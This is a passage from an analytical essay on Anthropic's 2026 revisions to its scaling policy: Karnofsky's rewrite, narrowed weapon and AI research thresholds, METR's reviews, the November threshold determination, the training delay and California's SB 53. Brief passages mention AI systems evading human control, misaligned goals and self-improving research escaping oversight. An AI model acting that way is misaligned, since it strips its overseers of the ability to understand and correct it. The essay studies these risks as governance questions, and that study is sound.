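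He also objected that the old security standard had led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. He thought those limits were a reasonable bet, but worried that the company had neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it more broadly. He argued that when staff consider a requirement unreasonable, they tend to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose.

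### Were the targets out of reach?

The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its weights against state-backed attackers at the next thresholds. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be similar. He expected competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity. He thought a company worked harder towards ambitious but achievable goals, and believed this was why resistance to jailbreaks had improved.

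Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that security level 5 is "currently not possible" to show how hard the higher standards were. However, the level it moved into its industry recommendations is roughly level 4. The quotation does not show that level 4 is impossible for a single company, though Karnofsky's point about the time available applies to both levels.

Several critics accepted that the targets were unrealistic and were angry for that reason. One had predicted for years that Anthropic would drop its security commitments before they took effect, and recalled employees dismissing the prediction as ignorance of the field. According to this critic, people had meanwhile made strategic decisions on the assumption that a leading AI company could keep its weights safe from China, so the original promise caused as much harm as its withdrawal.

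Another critic objected that commitments are meant for moments when keeping them looks like a bad idea, as with a threat of nuclear retaliation. The critic argued that everyone had known from the start that pausing mid-race would be unattractive, and that the race might have developed differently if rivals had firmly believed Anthropic would stop. This is possible but hard to test, and it assumes that a pause that mainly hurt Anthropic would have deterred rivals. Karnofsky said the situation did not resemble a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind would welcome a competitor's pause.

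Critics also objected that he treated politics as fixed. They argued that Anthropic's leaders had helped to make a pause seem unrealistic and could instead say publicly that they wanted one for everybody. Williams and Freund are milder. They accept that the collective action problem is real, but think Anthropic is doing less to secure stronger regulation than its own reasoning calls for. They also suggest promises that a company could easily keep on its own, such as setting a minimum staff or budget for the Roadmap's goals, or getting the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

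### Should a revision be judged on its merits?

Karnofsky objected to treating every loosened promise as a betrayal. He argued that the first version of most things is poor, and that a company that cannot correct its policy without disgrace will either keep bad rules or write empty ones. He wanted people to scrutinize closely whether revisions were improvements, without a strong presumption against those that loosened a commitment. He also pointed out that the policy had always allowed revision, and said he would have recommended a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat it as untouchable.

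The critics answered that Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to rely on the policy. One reported more than a dozen conversations in which employees presented it as a firm constraint on the company. In a published exchange, an employee insisted that the policy clearly set out when Anthropic would pause. When challenged after the rewrite, he replied that he had been describing the text then in force and had not promised that it would never change. The critic compared this with a website that assures users it will never share their private messages, then uses a clause in its privacy policy to change the rule and share them.

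Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He was less convinced that many people had made important plans based on that impression, and asked who had promised what to whom. Williams and Freund likewise find that Anthropic failed to correct the impression, and that some people have lost trust in its commitments as a result.

His standard is sensible for a board that has the evidence and time to examine a proposal. It is much less useful to outsiders, who cannot see the internal tests or the alternatives that management rejected. For them, a presumption against loosening works like a burden of proof, which the company can meet by giving good reasons. And if a company keeps a promise only while it still agrees with it, the promise adds little to what the company would have done anyway.

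Williams and Freund also worry that other companies could cite Anthropic's example to weaken their promises without adding Risk Reports or a roadmap. Meta softened its own rule on critical models six weeks after the rewrite, but the timing does not prove that Anthropic influenced the decision.

### Does a slow revision show that the clause had force?

Karnofsky was asked what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it at any time. He answered that this had not been his experience, and that the rewrite had taken a year of difficult work. He thought some friction was desirable, though somewhat less than he had encountered.

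The revision clause can explain little of the delay. It set no waiting period and required no public consultation, and Anthropic used it to adopt versions 2.1 and 2.2 during that same year. After the rewrite, version 3.1 followed in five weeks and version 3.2 less than four weeks after that. If the clause had been the main obstacle, these amendments should have been slow too. The time more likely went into drafting an unusually large change, persuading colleagues and preparing for the public reaction. One commenter summarized Karnofsky's reply as saying that the commitments had been inconvenient to revise and ought to be less so.

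A better argument for restraint is that the old commitments stayed in force, and affected what the company did, while an influential employee was trying to replace them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections under those rules, at some cost and without proof that its model was dangerous.

But Anthropic revised its hardest commitments before they applied. It wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", where the old text would have required a pause or security it did not expect to have. A year of friction delayed the change but did not preserve the commitment until it was needed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the board or the Trust improved the text during the process.

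### Amodei's defence and the November statement

The argument revived in the autumn, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In October, Dario Amodei defended the company's "race to the top" strategy, in which a safety-minded company competes at the frontier and draws others towards better practice. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese state control.

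These examples support the claim that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety or security. They are weaker evidence about its policy, since a company can make such sacrifices with or without a binding rule. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company with bold stands, some at substantial cost, and judged its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

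On 18 November, the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and a group of prominent figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such systems could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nobel and Turing Award winners had signed the statement. Other signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

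The statement is only three sentences long and does not specify which pledges it refers to. "Quietly" is a poor description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and defended at length. The word better describes the insider exclusion of May 2025. The statement also does not address Karnofsky's reasons.

Twelve days later, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for legislation.

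The announcement weakens the prediction that a company without a pause commitment will never pause. Anthropic had already stated in version 3.1 that it could pause even when the policy did not require it. But a company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume. Under the old ASL-3 rule, Anthropic could restart training only once it had met the security standard and established that the standard was sufficient for the model.

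### What the outside checks reach

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. At the time, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, but the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each find that the omissions are serious enough. In February 2026 Anthropic said that none of its models yet required a review, though it was running trials.

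If a model meets the first condition and Anthropic leaves the details of its monitoring out of the public report, it must send a nearly complete version to at least one expert reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review must have no close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on Anthropic's reasoning, any disagreements and whether the omissions were justified. These comments can embarrass the executives, but the reviewer cannot reverse their decision, and by then they have already approved the report and may have released the model.

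Karnofsky admitted that the threshold for a compulsory review should ideally have been lower. He explained that a reviewer with access to secrets would be hard to contradict in public, that few organizations had both the expertise and the independence, and that the drafters had spent their limited time on other things.

Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, partly closed this gap. The Trust can now request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not the two conditions hold, and Anthropic must carry it out. The review may be public or private. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, whereas version 3.0 only gave it the right to be consulted on them. Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly on matters such as model training, test results and safeguards. METR has since reviewed parts of the reports. In September, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the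 company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amodei had promised outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic's safety practices.

None of these checks gives an outsider a say over changes to the policy. An external reviewer assesses a Risk Report, which must discuss changes to safeguards and the Roadmap but not amendments to the policy. The yearly compliance review could establish whether the board voted and whether Anthropic published the new text in time, if the reviewer treats these as main procedures, but it does not cover whether an amendment was wise. Staff can report a breach of the policy, but an amendment the board properly approved is not a breach.

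Version 3.2 did not change the revision clause. The Trust can refuse a Risk Report that relies on competitors' behaviour and reject a reviewer it considers too friendly, but it still has no vote on the rules that give it these powers. The board could remove the powers by amending the policy, after hearing the trustees' objections.

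## Anthropic's threshold changes from April to November 2026

Anthropic amended its rewritten policy four times between April and July 2026, and three amendments changed the wording of a capability threshold. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 redefined the threshold for AI research, and version 3.3 redefined the one for new biological and chemical weapons. The board had to approve each change after consulting the Trust. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met the AI research threshold. The policy does not require a board vote for such a determination.

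| Threshold | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, judged by the pace of progress | AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI, and at twice the rate it would otherwise expect. AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration |
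| New biological and chemical weapons | AI could "significantly help" threat actors | AI could "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit |

### What each version changed

Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April, after readers pointed out that the February wording was ambiguous. "Doubling the rate of progress" could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, and Anthropic chose the first meaning.

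The two readings set very different thresholds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Part of the progress comes from more computing power, which AI does not speed up directly, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their work would have to speed up even more. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, or roughly four to nine times. A company whose researchers were twice as productive as before would therefore have met the threshold on one reading and been far from it on the other.

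Anthropic's choice fits the phrase "two years of AI progress" better than the alternative. However, the company described the amendment differently in two places. On its website, it called the updates "minor" and said they did not significantly change the policy's substance. In its changelog, it said the changes were mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this definition.

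Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the weapons threshold and refined the rules for publishing an analysis of a single model between two Risk Reports.

Version 3.4, of 8 July, revised the AI research threshold again and changed four rules for the Risk Reports. If Anthropic redacts the public version of a report, it must now disclose that it has done so, which it says was already its practice. Several outside reviewers may divide a report among them. A report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic must share the complete text with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have ordinary clearance.

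The last of these changes weakens a check, because fewer employees can now read the full report and object if the public version leaves out too much. Anthropic said that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. Most staff still get a version with minimal redactions.

### The threshold for new weapons

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the wording changed from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute". The current text is much more specific than that phrase. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon, a task for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred of the world's leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from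 top programmes, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

Suppose a team has already recruited such a specialist and expects to need three years. A model that finds the mistakes in the team's experiments and cuts the time to one year would help the team significantly, but it would not meet the new threshold if it could not have replaced the specialist.

One argument for the narrower test is that evaluators can at least try to find out whether a team without the specialist succeeds, whereas "significantly help" is vague enough for a company to argue about indefinitely. Anthropic also judges the need for a specialist as if the best AI models available were those of 2023, so a competitor's release can't make Anthropic's own model look harmless, as it could under Microsoft's framework.

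Anthropic said it made the revision to "better track the threat model of concern". Its explanation identifies the threshold that changed but omits that the new version is narrower, so it would fail the stricter of Zhu's two tests for such notices.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in its Risk Report of August 2026 that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. A model that may give such uplift might well have met the old threshold. The practical effect is limited, because at this threshold Anthropic itself plans only to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers. But Anthropic must also address any crossing in its Risk Reports, so the narrower threshold reduces what it has to explain.

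In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepted that a scarce expert losing their monopoly is a reasonable main scenario, but he worried about a threshold that considers no other route to a weapon.

### How the AI research threshold works

A company meets the AI research threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress for reasons probably related to the automation of AI research.

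For the first route, Anthropic built a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates that a model that could fully replace its researchers would score 85%. Its best internal model, Model 2, reached 62.8% by August, and the earlier Mythos Preview reached 54.8%. Anthropic excluded problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which is sensible if the test is to measure further progress. But the distance to the threshold then depends on which problems Anthropic keeps. Neither the problems nor the 85% line is in the policy, so management can change both without a board vote.

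The second route depends on a baseline, because Anthropic still defines double the rate of progress as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, so doubling the rate would require an 81-fold improvement in one year.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a company meets this condition. Suppose a company's models gain 20 points a year on some index of ability. If they used to gain 10 points a year, progress has doubled and the company has met the condition. If the company finds that they gained 12 points a year during an earlier period and adopts that as its baseline, the factor falls to 1.67. The models would then have to gain 24 points a year, so the threshold has risen by a fifth without any change in the models.

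In February the baseline was progress between 2018 and 2024. By July it was the fastest rate over at least three generations of models without significant contributions from AI. The newer baseline excludes a short burst of progress and avoids comparing today's models with a slow period long ago. It also leaves more for Anthropic to decide, because the policy doesn't name an index, give a figure for the baseline, or specify when AI's contributions became significant. In March 2025, Anthropic had published an estimate of its baseline, about 35-fold a year.

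Version 3.4 also settled whether the threshold is met when AI merely keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was 12 points a year, but good ideas have since become harder to find, and without AI the models would now gain only 6. With AI they gain 13, which is more than double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect but barely above the earlier rate. Under the July text, the company has not met the threshold, because progress must be double both rates.

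Anthropic explained that in such a case the trend might simply continue. It wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace, but it admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

That is a good reason if speed is the only danger. But Anthropic also warned in its share-offering documents that it might lose visibility into research done by AI, to a point where no group of humans could easily understand or control it. That could happen as easily at 13 points a year as at 24, and the revised definition would cover it only if the models could replace the entire research staff.

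### Mowshowitz's wider objection

Mowshowitz found the new AI research wording harder to parse but acceptable. It bothered him that companies revise such definitions so readily, and he wrote that he now takes safety frameworks seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects a company to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically falls short.

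He thought companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a crossing "should not count", because if-then commitments are meant to settle the response beforehand and people who are about to release a product tend to find reasons to discount a crossing. He did not want to ban loosening, because he argued that companies would never adopt a strict rule if they could never relax it. But he wanted a much higher bar for loosening, above all for changes made with a particular event in view, and he wanted companies to keep following some rules they had come to think were mistaken, even at a real disadvantage. He also credited Anthropic and OpenAI with good decisions so far about what to release.

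The July amendment is an awkward case for this standard. It took effect on 8 July, and the August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. Anthropic therefore used a week-old definition to make what turned out to be a very close judgment.

### The August report and METR's 1.97

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered the report's release on 14 August. Anthropic saw signs that AI was speeding up its research, but the company was not slowing development broadly. It also kept Model 2 for internal use.

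Anthropic treated the doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it described the acute danger as a year in which effective computing power grows by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion, and wrote that a doubling of the pace would not show that such growth had begun. A company can reasonably set a threshold well short of the danger, but it then has a weaker excuse for disputing whether the threshold has been crossed.

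The public and private versions of the report gave different impressions. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the public finding that leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

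METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures for one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than a factor of 2", which could also describe an acceleration of 1.2.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

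This was the second time METR had examined Anthropic's reasoning on automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of the February report in May, and published one review of the text it had received and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Outside reviewers can thus get a company to change what it writes about a threshold, even though they have no say in the threshold itself.

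METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal report, and the reviewers called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

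By then the Trust had the power to order an external review of the August report, but according to The Next Web and Mowshowitz, it had not used that power. METR's reviews took place because Anthropic agreed to them.

### How fast was Anthropic's research going?

Alongside its November review, METR published a broader study. METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

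METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The most public part of its evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

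The factor depends on the baseline, and it fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Other reasonable choices in the analysis produced factors between 1.1 and 2.9. Brinsa notes that slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

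METR guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, because progress had roughly doubled and AI plausibly explained most of the increase.

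The argument is strong when the new rate is compared with Anthropic's own past rate. It is less clear when the new rate is compared with the rate Anthropic would now expect without AI, which version 3.4 also requires. Suppose the old rate was 10 points a year and the new one is 19. If AI accounts for 80% of the 9 extra points, other factors account for 1.8, so the rate without AI would be 11.8. The new rate is only 1.6 times that. This calculation is rough, and harder problems might have pushed the rate without AI below 10. But it shows that people who agree on all of METR's central figures can disagree about whether Anthropic has met its threshold.

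### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and investors learned about the threshold from successive versions of its prospectus. The sequence below is based on the passages Zinner compared.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Acceleration below a factor of 2 as of 15 July |
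| 26 October | First public filing | No current model designated as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | First amendment to the filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | Plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
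| 10 November | Second amendment to the filing | Anthropic has met it |

The last two entries are compatible. Anthropic wrote on 10 November that it based its determination on its expectations for future models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because it requires the company only to "observe or expect" the doubling. METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, so the threshold had still not been reached by the first route.

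Counting expected acceleration makes the threshold stricter, because benchmarks measure only models that researchers have already built. By the time the scores show a faster trend, research has been moving faster for months. Anthropic conceded in its 2 November filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, a mistake that a company waiting for proof would repeat.

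A forecast is even harder for outsiders to examine than a benchmark. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

The published wording attributes the determination only to "we", but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer presumably made it, because the policy gives them the final word on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They did not need the consent of the board or the Trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote, according to Brinsa, that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

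Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy did not require one, though the risk section of a prospectus is an odd place for a company to disclose that it has crossed its most important safety threshold. The policy's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis applies when Anthropic determines that an *internally deployed model* poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and a determination about the pace of research falls outside that rule. Anthropic could therefore wait for its next Risk Report, due between mid-November and mid-February. Securities law, which makes companies liable for misleading investors, may have given it a more urgent reason to update the text.

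### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could tell readers when a conclusion depended on evidence it was not allowed to show them.

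According to Zinner, the redactions covered forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic then based its determination. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers would need that analysis to judge how serious the crossing is, because a doubling is much less alarming if a shortage of computing power or good experiments is about to slow progress.

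Outsiders can't reconstruct the missing evidence from Anthropic's products. Mowshowitz observes that a single jump when Mythos appeared could explain the data from released models, and that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models Anthropic never released.

Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would make the danger worse. But it would not justify withholding the evidence from a regulator or from reviewers bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted study to none, and suggested that Congress demand the complete version. Brinsa reports that METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

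### What the determination required

At this threshold, Anthropic's plan includes the "moonshot" security research and the central development records from its Roadmap. It also includes systematic assessments of whether Claude behaves as intended, and internal testing that finds more ways around the safeguards than participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme do.

Anthropic must report on all of this in its Risk Reports, subject to external review. In the August report, it said it planned to complete these measures by the time its models reached the threshold. Mowshowitz judged then that Anthropic was not close to completing them, and that they would not be enough if it did.

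The recommendations for the whole industry go much further. Under them, a developer at this point should be able to argue convincingly that even an attacker backed by a leading state could not steal its models or use them to do catastrophic harm, and that its own chief executive could not misuse them. Anthropic has promised only to discuss how it compares with that standard.

It is doubtful whether the determination triggered the policy's stricter rules. The compulsory external review and the two promises to delay development depend on there being a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the AI research threshold. On 10 November the company had met the threshold through its rate of progress, but its newest released model had not. One could argue that a company that has crossed the threshold must be treating some model as highly capable or be about to have one,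 and the promises to delay do cover models that Anthropic will develop imminently. But the external review rule applies to a model in the report, and this report may not include a highly capable one. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so he would decide whether the rules apply.

Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Under an if-then commitment, the company would have worked out the implications in advance.

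The episode supports part of Karnofsky's argument for the February rewrite. He had expected more candid findings if crossing a threshold no longer forced the company to stop. Nine months later, and nine days before its shares went on sale, Anthropic declared a crossing that it could have disputed for some time. Mowshowitz's prediction that companies would redefine or ignore an inconvenient crossing did not come true here, but this crossing was not very inconvenient because it had so few automatic consequences.

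### The pause of 30 November

On 30 November, in the essay that also proposed legislation, Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down. News outlets described the step differently. Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) focused on training. According to Rojas, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Models already on sale stayed available.

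Amodei wanted to use the delay to improve the security of the model weights and the next model's alignment. He did not attribute the delay to any specific incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to other work, including alignment. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve future ones.

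The waiting period directly addresses the danger behind the AI research threshold because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next. It is also short, since two weeks would lengthen the cycle by about an eighth if a new generation arrived every four months.

The timing suggests that the delay was connected to the determination of 10 November, but the policy did not require it, and Amodei called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral". One of the policy's two mandatory rules applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, but Amodei wrote of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". The other applies only if every such competitor can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. If they could, Amodei would have had less reason to ask for legislation.

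Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in cases its commitments do not cover, and the current text adds that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. That sentence sets no conditions for starting or ending a pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Management will decide whether it is satisfied, and it has published no measure of progress that others could use to check its decision.

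Amodei hopes to "formalize" these steps over time. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day wait into its policy, the chief executive could not drop it without a board vote and a published amendment. While the wait appears only in an essay, he can shorten it if a competitor's release makes two weeks seem too long, and the revision clause does not require him to tell anyone.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, at a time when the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. The delay was six weeks, and one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost. Still, companies have often defended flexible revision clauses by citing the commercial cost of stopping, and in this case the cost was lower than that defence assumes.

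## California's duty to publish and justify changes

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and justify any material change to it within 30 days. The rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A company can be fined for breaking its framework, but it writes that framework itself, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone else to approve changes.

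### Whom the law covers and what it requires

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only "large" developers need a framework, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

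The framework must address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

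SB 53 requires each covered company to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and internal governance. One of the ten is "revisiting and updating" the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. Every covered company therefore needs some kind of revision clause, but the law does not specify who must propose, review or approve a change.

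Four further duties affect revisions:

- The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate.
- If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.
- When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report by the time of release. The report summarises the risk assessments made under the framework, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
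- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework or its management of catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

The fine depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue limit. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a company that ignored a safeguard for 60 days might have committed one violation or 60. Stelling and colleagues also found it legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

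Only California's attorney general can sue for these fines. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents from retaliation if they tell the attorney general that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. An employee could use this protection to warn about a dangerous new threshold even if the company had adopted it lawfully, though the penalty provision contains no fine for choosing a bad threshold.

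SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, so it can also give legal force to a revision clause. If the framework requires a board vote on every amendment and management skips the vote, the attorney general can seek a fine. A weak clause gives the state much less to enforce. OpenAI's compliance framework, for example, commits the company only to presenting material updates for oversight, so the state could enforce the presentation but could not require a vote. A company could also use a strict clause's own procedure to replace it with a looser one.

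### What the law leaves to the company

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A company has to describe the thresholds it uses but can lawfully choose very high ones. No state official approves the framework or any amendment. There is a practical argument for not requiring approval, since California would need staff who could judge whether a threshold for biological weapons was sound, and the legislature's stated aim was transparency. But a company that thinks a safeguard is too expensive can remove the requirement and explain why.

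The law also leaves "material modification" undefined, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the law does not include "material" among the terms to review.

Raising a capability threshold would be a material change on almost any reading. Smaller amendments are harder to classify. The statute applies "material" to the framework as a whole, not to individual commitments as Zhu does. Anthropic's insider exclusion of May 2025 changed one footnote in a long document. A company making such a change today could argue that the framework was materially the same, even if the footnote removed hundreds of employees from the threats its security had to withstand. The company would decide first whether the change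 was material, and the attorney general could contest that decision only in court.

A company can also loosen an obligation without amending the framework, in which case the duty to justify a modification doesn't apply.

| What the company does | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Raises a threshold in the framework | Publication of the new framework and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material |
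| Invokes an escape clause | Compliance with any conditions in the clause |
| Replaces a test that the framework does not specify | No justification for the replacement |
| Finds that a model is below the threshold | No outside approval of the finding |

If the company then releases a new model, it still has to summarise its risk assessment and avoid misleading statements. It could report a score of 45% in the summary without mentioning that the model would have scored 55% on the previous version of the test. Whether the omission made the summary misleading would depend on what else the company had told readers.

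Even when SB 53 requires a justification, it doesn't specify how much detail to include. Zhu argues that the legislature asked for the wrong thing, because a reader who wants to check the reasons for a change also needs a list of what changed. Google DeepMind's revision of September 2025, before the law took effect, illustrates the problem. The company had defined one AI research threshold as progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. The revised version referred only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind described its threshold definitions as "sharpened" in its announcement, although this one no longer included a figure or a specific period for comparison.

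Companies may also redact a published framework to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the type of information removed and the reason, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### A threshold raised the day before release

In the earlier example, the company's new model solves 55% of the laboratory-planning tasks, above the threshold of 50%, before the required protection against theft is ready. On day 0, management raises the threshold to 60%. The company releases the model on day 1 and publishes its reason for the change on day 30.

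California's statute doesn't require a company to get permission or give notice before changing its policy. The 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying the change most naturally runs from the date of the modification, but the statute doesn't specify whether that means the date of the decision or the date the new rule takes effect.

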